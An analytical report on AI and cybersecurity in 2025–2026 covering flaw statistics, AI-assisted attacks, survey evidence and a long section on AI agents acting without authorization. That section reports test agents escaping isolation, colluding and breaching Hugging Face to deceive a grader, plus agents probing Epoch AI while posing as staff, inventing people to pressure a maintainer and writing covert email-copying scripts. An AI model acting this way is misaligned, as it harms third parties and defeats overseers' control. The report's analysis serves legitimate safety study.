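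At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) adds that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. These findings are good evidence that attackers' methods have changed little, but they aren't evidence that attackers rarely use AI, because an attack run by AI agents can begin in the same four ways. The ConnectWise intrusions, for example, would count as misuse of valid accounts.

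Broad categories can also hide a change that AI may have caused. Sophos cites figures from the security company Mandiant in which voice phishing was the second most common way into a network, at 11% of cases, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. A statistic that combined the two would show only 17% and hide the fall in email phishing. Mandiant also describes a move from generic messages to personalised ones written with language models.

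The NCSC's review covers the year to 31 August 2026, and attackers began using ARTEX around August, so the review contains almost none of these campaigns.

### Attacks on AI systems

The largest dataset on attacks on AI counts software flaws rather than incidents. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security vendor TrendAI, identifies 6,086 flaws in a public catalogue that affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025. Some flaws belong to several categories, so the category shares add up to more than 100%.

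| Category | Flaws, 2018–2025 | Share of all AI flaws | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | +22% | 18% |
| Machine learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | +52% | 33% |
| Language model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | +80% | 45% |
| Model security | 876 | 14.4% | +76% | 40% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | −11% | 27% |
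| Agents | 363 | 6.0% | +255% | 41% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | +100% | 47% |
| MCP servers, which connect models to tools | 102 | 1.7% | from 0 to 95 | 38% |

The 6.0% for agents understates their current importance, because it averages over years when hardly anyone used them. In 2025, agents accounted for 263 of 2,130 AI flaws, or about 12%, up from 5% the year before. Hardware still had a larger number of serious flaws over the whole period, roughly 560 compared with 150 for agents.

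Girnus and colleagues use a catalogue that lists flaws when somebody discloses them, whether or not an attacker ever uses them, so their data can't support their conclusion that attackers are following AI into production use. In 2021, the number of recorded AI flaws jumped from 194 to 539, mainly because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine learning framework.

The count is also a poor measure of prompt injection. Among AI flaws with a recorded type, the most common was cross-site scripting, an old weakness in web pages, followed by code injection. A vendor can fix such flaws in a particular product, but language models in general tend to follow hidden instructions. The risk of prompt injection could therefore be high even though the count for agents is low.

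Incident reports show that many attackers target AI systems to gain access they can use or sell. In the Salesloft/Drift incident, attackers took tokens that connected a chatbot to other services and used them to enter companies' Salesforce customer databases. Sophos found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

Attackers often target LiteLLM, a program that gives companies a single connection to many AI providers and may store the keys to all of them. IT-Online (2026) reports that TrendAI found more than 23,000 copies reachable from the internet. In 2026, attackers exploited a LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours, using SQL injection, an older attack with a known technical fix, to target the databases that held the keys.

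Amazon set up decoy systems that captured ARTEX activity in October and November 2026. In the most prominent campaign, thieves used stolen keys to run models that searched for more keys. The victim pays the model fees, which pushes the cost of an attempt in the earlier profit formula towards zero. This also gives criminals a reason to attack AI accounts even if nothing valuable is connected to them.

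Other attackers exploit people's interest in AI tools. Sophos describes fake download pages for Claude, malicious instructions in shared ChatGPT conversations, and a compromised extension for a popular code editor that distributed password-stealing software. Sophos counts fake downloads as attacks on AI, although they target people looking for an AI program. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI a target-rich zone for cyber attackers in 2025* (2025) describes more direct attacks on AI, in which intruders exploited flaws in tools for building agents and then installed malware and ransomware.

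There are few well-documented cases of prompt injection costing a victim a known amount. This is evidence that injection does not yet dominate, at least by recorded losses. It is weaker evidence that injection is rare, because an agent can take a harmful action without mentioning it in its answer, as happened in the contests. The victim may later notice only that data is missing and blame a stolen password.

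### Faster discovery of flaws

AI's effect on finding software flaws became widely visible in October 2026, with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. PHP's maintainers had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024, but The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that people had judged them too complex to exploit.

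On 30 July, the security firm Calif joined an OpenAI programme for finding flaws in open-source software. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) recounts that Calif researcher Ryan Austin found several ways to attack PHP two days later. Calif reported a flaw on 11 August, and the Google-owned security company Wiz independently found the same flaw eight days later. Both companies used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

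Two teams with similar AI tools found the same flaws within three weeks, which suggests that attackers could have found them too. According to the theory, such overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. PHP released its fixes 71 days after Calif's first report.

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon, which recorded the attempt, doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws. They may have found the flaws themselves, or news could have leaked from one of the many companies preparing defences.

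Wiz, whose owner makes one of the models it praised, claimed that one researcher with AI had done in a week what would take a large team months. Austin was more cautious and said that no model finds every flaw "with simple prompts". His caution is less reassuring because he also said he had used no special models or tools, so an equally skilled attacker could have done the same.

After the fixes came out, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes and later millions. Security researchers confirmed a successful attack only several days later, when Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reported that decoy servers had captured one. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC sent organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts.

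Old software may keep PHP flaws useful to attackers long after the first wave of attempts. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations run versions without active support, so their owners couldn't simply install the standard update.

In another case in 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a security product for companies' mobile devices, within 24 hours of the publication of a demonstration exploit. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had just cut the deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI, but an organisation that met this deadline could still have patched two days after the attacks began.

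These fast cases aren't typical, because slow ones rarely make the news and, as Mosk's figures showed, most flaws never attract an attacker. The short times are still a good guide to how quickly a company must deal with the few flaws that attackers want.

### What the records leave out

Each source covers only some attacks. Anthropic can inspect how people use Claude, so its reports cover attackers who use Claude. Someone running an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no such record with a developer. The Anthropic cases from 2025 therefore made closed American models look central, whereas the ARTEX instances that the FBI describes ran mostly on Chinese models. Victims also decide what to disclose, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise striking cases.

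Even a victim who discloses everything may not know that the attacker used AI. Sophos identified AI's role in STAC6994 because the attacker left the whole development system on a machine that Sophos could examine. The company believes that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can directly prove. The trend in recorded cases is also hard to interpret, because the number will rise if investigators get better at recognising AI, even if attackers don't use it more.

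Some errors inflate the record instead. In 2025, the security company ESET discovered what appeared to be the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, but it later turned out to be most likely an academic prototype. Sophos investigated a fake AI investment platform that cost a British victim hundreds of thousands of pounds. The fraudsters talked about AI for months, but a different person seems to have operated each fake identity. A search for "AI fraud" would find this case but miss a fraud in which a model wrote every message and none mentioned AI.

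Attackers' own logs aren't reliable either. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon couldn't verify what ARTEX agents claimed to have achieved outside its decoy systems. It also reports that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles on the open internet, but some may belong to legitimate testers.

Incident records can't include a new threat until its first case. A list of incidents compiled in June 2026 would have included nothing on the scale of the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. ARTEX went from release to use in attacks in about a month. Someone who waits for several years of incident data before recognising a threat could miss most of its growth.

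### Counts and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes both the number of complaints and the money lost, so we can compare how types of crime rank on each measure. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, almost a fifth of the total, while investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion.

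The Record also reports that online fraud of all kinds made up 45% of complaints but 85% of losses. That is an average loss of about $39,000 per fraud complaint and $6,000 per other complaint. AI's help with fraud could therefore matter more financially than its better-publicised help with hacking. The centre (IC3) put losses from breaches of personal and company data at about $1.7 billion in total. If AI increased fraud losses by a tenth, it would add about as much as if it doubled the losses from these breaches.

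British records show a similar gap. In a government survey described in ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* (2026), 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the past year and only 1% ransomware. Yet a single ransomware attack, on the retailer Marks and Spencer, cost an estimated £300 million or more, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). A phishing email can be the first step of a ransomware attack, and the damage then counts as phishing if threats are ranked by entry method but as ransomware if they are ranked by outcome.

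Neither ranking accounts for espionage well. Storm-0940 mainly steals data, and a stolen design or diplomatic message has no agreed price. Horne linked three quarters of the incidents affecting British critical infrastructure to hostile states and warned that these states are establishing footholds now to use in a future conflict. Until a state uses its foothold, the victim may have little financial loss to report.

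## Incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization

From July 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents attacked outside systems that no person had chosen as targets. Forecasters who expect agents themselves to become a main concern of AI security rely heavily on these cases. The most serious ones happened in tests with some safeguards switched off, so people disagree about what to predict from them.

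### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

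METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

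The agents got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, partly by using login credentials that users had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and three days later disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible. OpenAI had not noticed the attack. On 19 July, an alert revealed that agents were also breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and announced on 21 July that OpenAI's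 models were behind the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded an internal server, and investigators discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

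### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had a task they couldn't complete, because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they assumed that an automated grader would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to deceive the grader, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. No such grader existed, and OpenAI was not checking their methods, so they could have just submitted the flags.

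OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. If agents go after solutions, a company can predict their targets by working out where the solutions are. This is harder if agents go after anything that might help, because the targets then depend on the agents' guesses, which can be wrong. For example, one coordinating agent sent others to find out whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the test's target machines, but it wasn't.

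METR's evidence shows that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The agents' written reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

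That figure is much higher than the share of agents that found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. A test that runs one agent at a time could therefore measure a low rate of misbehaviour without showing how readily other agents join in.

METR's numbers are more reliable than its account of motives. Three investigators, one of them from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working through about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely on agents for most of the reading, and those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, although the falsified entries METR found were obvious small trials. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

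### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. A malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* later reported that four versions of Claude had breached outside systems.

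OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that one agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal Australian government server. Australia opened a forensic investigation. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* appears to describe the same case as unauthorised access to the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes another case, which OpenAI was slow to make public.

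The main incident involving a Google model happened outside Google. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of BleepingComputer's reporting, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly instructed them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark. They made more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs, and some posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

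Reports from ordinary use describe less damage. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes a Reuters review of more than 24 internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by its agent Muse. One employee discovered that Muse had read private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called such cases isolated and attributed several of the reports to hallucinations, meaning that Muse had made things up. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to reach apps on employees' accounts but had obtained no data. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

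On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may stem from training models to resist prompt injection. If that is right, a defence against attacks on AI contributed to an agent's unauthorised behaviour, so progress against the first threat can't be assumed to be progress against the second.

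### Two tests by the AI Security Institute

AISI had its own incident in July while comparing two cyber ranges. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

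Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI published another test on 28 September, this time with simulated targets, in which agents could attack software suppliers outside their assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

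| Case | Safeguards switched off | Internet access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | Hacking classifiers, production instructions, automatic review of risky actions | Blocked or restricted, but agents got through | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| AISI's range comparison, July | Developers' hacking classifiers | Deliberately open | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
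| AISI's simulation, September | OpenAI's hacking classifiers | Simulated | 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol |

Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but part of the gap may reflect skill. If only completed attacks count, a model that hacks better will score higher even if it doesn't attempt more of them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in some of the independent tests in OpenAI's system card, Astra asked for permission and then went ahead without a person's approval, which skill doesn't explain.

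OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This can be consistent with AISI's result, because a model can break fewer rules across many kinds of task and still attack more often in one demanding situation. The demanding situation is more relevant to forecasting serious incidents.

### A growing threat or badly run tests?

Sceptics point to the test conditions. AISI had given its agents open internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. The software developer and writer Simon Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and mentions suspicions that such disclosures were publicity for the developers' models. Publicity would be an unlikely motive for AISI, which sells no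 models, or for Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

Impossible tasks provide the best evidence for the sceptics. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of AISI's agents also had faulty instructions, and wrongly concluded that they could succeed only by going beyond their task.

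OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that it checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, the results suggest that rates from stripped-down tests don't reliably predict what a customer's agent will do.

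The sceptics' remedy, ordinary isolation, would have worked for AISI, because the agents there didn't escape from anything. It is a weaker answer to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had controls meant to keep those agents off the internet, and isolation of that kind had been good enough for earlier models, but these agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Stricter isolation might have stopped them, and so might leaving the tests switched off after the trouble in early July.

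Those who see a growing threat can point to how the behaviour developed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the model probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. Training rewarded some of this probing because it helped the model complete tasks. The longer OpenAI let agents reason during ExploitGym, the more likely they were to join the message board. Developers want agents that can work for days, so they are unlikely to solve the problem by making agents less persistent.

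Faulty tasks also occur outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files, but it had no internet access, so it tried to break into an internal server to get the files. Broken links, expired passwords and requests that can't be met are common in offices. AISI also saw agents exceed their authorization in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

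The two readings are partly compatible, because a fault in the set-up often starts the misbehaviour and the model's ability determines how far it goes. Better test design should reduce incidents at AI laboratories, but it will help less at companies that give agents access to real accounts and can't check every task in advance.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without the safeguards that customers get, and repeat this with each new model. If faulty tests are the main cause, unsanctioned actions should almost disappear once the tasks are solvable and the limits are clear, and stay rare as models improve. If the threat grows with capability, the rate should rise from model to model even under those conditions. AISI's simulation is a start, but it covered only two models from one company,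 which is too few to establish a trend.

Such an experiment would need very many runs, because even a low rate of attacks can matter. If the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured in ExploitGym also applied to Astra's 29.2% in AISI's simulation, the rate would fall to about 0.3%, or some 2,900 attacks in a million comparable runs. Nobody has shown that the reduction carries over, and most everyday tasks offer much less reason to attack anything. But even at a rate of 0.3%, a hundred runs would contain no attack about three quarters of the time, so finding none would tell us little.

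Researchers also need to know whether agents understood that their targets were real. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. An agent that attacks because it thinks it is in an exercise might stop if it saw clear signs that real people were involved. The agents in METR's transcripts recognised that the attack was wrong and continued, which is less reassuring.

Counts of disclosed incidents can't yet settle the matter. Like counts of AI-assisted crime, they rise when people look harder, and OpenAI and AISI both reviewed old tests after July. The reports about Muse and Grok Bot come from ordinary use, which makes them more relevant to customers, but nobody has published how many tasks those agents completed without trouble. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. With logs of both incidents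 and total runs, forecasters could calculate an incident rate.

### How priorities moved

The British government responded within months. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced work on ways to contain incidents involving agents. He also promised to amend a cyber security bill before Parliament to address "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Budget then provided the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. It also put £154 million into strengthening cyber defences.

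This is a large change for a threat with few known victims. Ministers were reacting to the incidents described above, so the change isn't independent evidence that the threat will grow. Some of their claims also went beyond the evidence. Narayan, for example, called it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like the Australian one, but gave no date.

The government is considering rules for reporting serious incidents and near misses, which could supply some of the missing data. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objects in ITPro's report that the plans have no timetable and put no obligation on AI developers. The duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services. Such a rule would not have covered the warnings of May and June, which only OpenAI could see.

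OpenAI's plan for releasing Astra treats both unauthorised action by the model and misuse by people as possible causes of severe harm. A dozen American states, including California, are suing the company over its safety measures, and California's complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast points to a date between March and September 2027, but it concerns what agents could do, so it wouldn't be refuted if no takeover happened by then.

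Public alarm may also make future records less reliable. After technical failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. The investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

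## Surveys of experts and security managers

Forecasters can learn little from records and tests about attacks that are rare or have yet to happen. Surveys can cover such attacks because experts can judge a threat that has left no data, but readers then have to work out what the experts based their judgements on. In recent surveys, frontier AI specialists and people who run security at ordinary organisations named different threats, partly because they were asked different questions.

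### How 14 experts ranked remedies

The most detailed survey on AI security specifically is the research agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026. They invited 30 people to be interviewed, held five interviews of about an hour each, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects, the researchers merged duplicates, and each participant scored the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating the people involved. Two researchers also searched public sources for serious work already under way.

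Gekker and colleagues converted the importance scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and averaged the points. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula assigns a fourth group a quarter of the value.

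A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Its published average and spread fit nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. These ratings give an average of (4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 0) ÷ 9 = 46.89. The strategy's cost-effectiveness is 0.18, so the formula's denominator must be about 260. As an invented example, an average effort of 65 and three existing efforts would give that number.

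| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage by states | 46.89 | Hub of guidance and training materials | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government intelligence for AI developers | 46.75 | Audits of AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| 3 | Rules for agents' access to outside systems | 46.00 | Specifications for top-tier test attacks (red-teaming) | 1.27 |
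| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects weights and data during use | 42.73 | Plans for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management framework for agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Joint public and private investment in security | 38.50 | Threat models of AI attacking its host's computers | 0.65 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information on incidents | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
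| 8 | Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how hacking capabilities affect society | 0.53 |
| 10 | Provable limits on what an unaligned AI can do | 35.20 | Standard terminology | 0.51 |

The table follows the scores. Gekker and colleagues' own lists differ slightly because they merged three information-sharing projects. In the cost-effectiveness list, they also left out audits and added government background checks, which had ranked eleventh.

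The two columns differ because cost-effectiveness is higher for cheap projects that few people are working on. The resource hub has an importance of only 8.75, less than a fifth of deterrence's, but the denominator in its formula is nearly 70 times smaller. A small team can write guidance, whereas a deterrence strategy needs a government and tamper-proof hardware needs years of engineering. Rules for agents' access rank third on importance but have a cost-effectiveness of only 0.03. A project can therefore be very cost-effective and still do little about the worst threats.

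The stretched scale makes both rankings depend heavily on individual ratings. If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, it would have fallen from first place to seventh. On the original scale, deterrence averaged 4.0, while the next three projects in the column averaged between about 4.3 and 4.4. The hub's figures are consistent with twelve ratings, only one of which was a 5. If that person had chosen a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have dropped from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have missed the top ten.

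The stretched scale is defensible, since preventing one disaster may be worth more than many small improvements. But the exact order of projects in the importance column means little. Each project there seems to have received a 5 from at least three people, so it is safer to treat them as a group that several experts consider vital.

### Which threats the experts seem to fear

Nobody at the workshop ranked threats, and a ranking of remedies can differ from a ranking of the threats they address. In a hypothetical case, threat A would cost $10 billion and its best remedy would prevent 10% of that loss, while threat B would cost $2 billion and its best remedy would prevent 80%. B's remedy would rank higher because it would save $1.6 billion, compared with $1 billion for A's, even though A is the larger threat.

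With that caution, the importance column suggests that the experts are strongly concerned about states attacking AI developers. Five of the ten projects mainly protect developers or their model weights: deterrence, intelligence for developers, confidential computing, joint investment and tamper-proof hardware. Two more would limit what agents can do. Secure code is the only project aimed at software in general, and none specifically targets fraud, phishing or ransomware. The experts may consider those threats serious but think others are already dealing with them.

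The ratings of some projects don't show which threat the raters had in mind. Rules for agents' access, for example, would limit the damage both from an agent hijacked by a prompt injection and from one that attacks without instructions. The project on AI attacking its host's computers is also ambiguous, because its original description had the model attacking autonomously but "at the direction of an attacker", which makes it partly an attack by a person.

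That project scored 29.13 on importance, outside the top ten. The experts must have scored it before publication, and in the month of publication OpenAI discovered that its agents were breaking into its own infrastructure. Repeating the workshop with the same people would be a cheap way to learn how much one incident changes expert opinion.

### The sample and the authors' interests

Fourteen people is a small sample, and not all of them rated every project. Gekker and colleagues found the participants largely through their professional networks, which they acknowledge may have biased the selection. People who know one another are likely to read the same reports and share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

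Several authors could also profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them are co-founders with equity. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Audits and red-teaming specifications later ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring agents, and several of the recommendations on agents would increase demand for them.

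The authors disclose all this, and RAND sent the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected. The reviewers saw the full disclosure and had to assess whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest. Reviewers can catch a biased scoring rule or an unsupported recommendation this way, but they can't tell how people outside the authors' networks would have voted.

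The researchers' interests do little to explain the importance column, since Irregular has no obvious way to sell a deterrence strategy. The cost-effectiveness column deserves more suspicion because it depends on their count of existing efforts. If they overlook the only existing project, the formula divides by 1 instead of 2 and the score doubles. Gekker and colleagues concede that they may have missed confidential work in industry and government, though they tried to find it through informal inquiries.

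### What security managers report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, asked whether various cyber risks had increased over the past year. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics and public-sector cybersecurity leaders. Of these, 87% said AI vulnerabilities had increased, compared with 77% for fraud and phishing, 65% for supply-chain disruption, 58% for the exploitation of software flaws and 54% for ransomware.

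On this basis, the World Economic Forum reports that respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The question doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures how many people noticed an increase and not how large they thought it was. If 87% of respondents think that AI vulnerabilities grew slightly and 77% think that fraud doubled, fraud is the faster-growing risk. A new risk can also grow quickly simply because it starts from almost nothing. Deccan Herald's *AI is accelerating cybersecurity risks at unprecedented speed* reports that about 87% of organisations in the Asia-Pacific region had experienced AI vulnerabilities, which the survey can't establish because it asked what people thought.

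The label "AI vulnerabilities" is also vague. In the Asia-Pacific results, 41% of respondents named data leaks linked to generative AI as a top concern, and 26% named attackers' growing capabilities. An employee can cause a leak without any attacker by pasting a confidential document into a chatbot. Some of the 87% may have been thinking of this kind of carelessness, which is outside all three classes of attack.

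The survey's question about behaviour is more informative. The share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. Gekker and colleagues cite the 37% figure as evidence that the gap between AI adoption and security readiness is widening. The 64% figure suggests that organisations were catching up on this measure, although a process that exists on paper may not find many security problems.

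Analysts at Gartner, a research and advisory company, classified threats for its 2026–2027 ThreatScape without a poll. According to IT-Online, they sort threats by how much good information is available about them and by whether organisations can manage them or attackers have the advantage. The four threats in the critical group are deepfakes, the compromise of AI applications, prompt injection and attacks on software supply chains.

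"Critical" here means that a threat is hard to predict and that attackers have a significant advantage. Ordinary ransomware could cause greater losses and still fall outside the group if organisations understand it well. The categories also overlap, since an attacker can compromise an AI application through prompt injection, so attacks on AI take two of the four places partly because of how Gartner divides the subject. Gartner also has a commercial interest, because it recommends its own framework as part of the solution.

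In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Ten said data poisoning worried them most, while only two said adversarial examples, the doctored inputs that researchers had studied for years. The interviewers suspected that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

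Only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one respondent said it "looks futuristic". Of the 25 that answered a question about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to protect their machine learning systems. Six years later, attackers who target AI systems mostly want keys and passwords. The answers show how a memorable incident can shape what managers fear, but they don't count as a failed prediction because the interviewers didn't ask for a forecast.

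### Different threats or different evidence

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups protect different things. A retailer that uses a model over the internet doesn't hold the model's weights, so it doesn't need to worry about a foreign intelligence service stealing them. An AI developer faces phishing and ransomware as well as weight theft, but it can buy established products to defend against the first two. Experts looking for gaps in the field would naturally concentrate on the threats those products don't cover.

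Chief executives and security chiefs disagree about which threats matter most. In the executive summary of its survey, the World Economic Forum (2026) reports that chief executives now rank fraud first and are paying more attention to AI vulnerabilities, whereas chief information security officers remain most concerned about ransomware and supply chains. Both groups work in the same kinds of organisation, so differences in exposure can't easily explain this. Personal experience may be part of the reason, since 73% of respondents said fraud had affected them or someone in their network during 2025. Differences in responsibility may also matter, because a security chief has to restore systems after a ransomware attack but may have no say over how the finance department approves payments.

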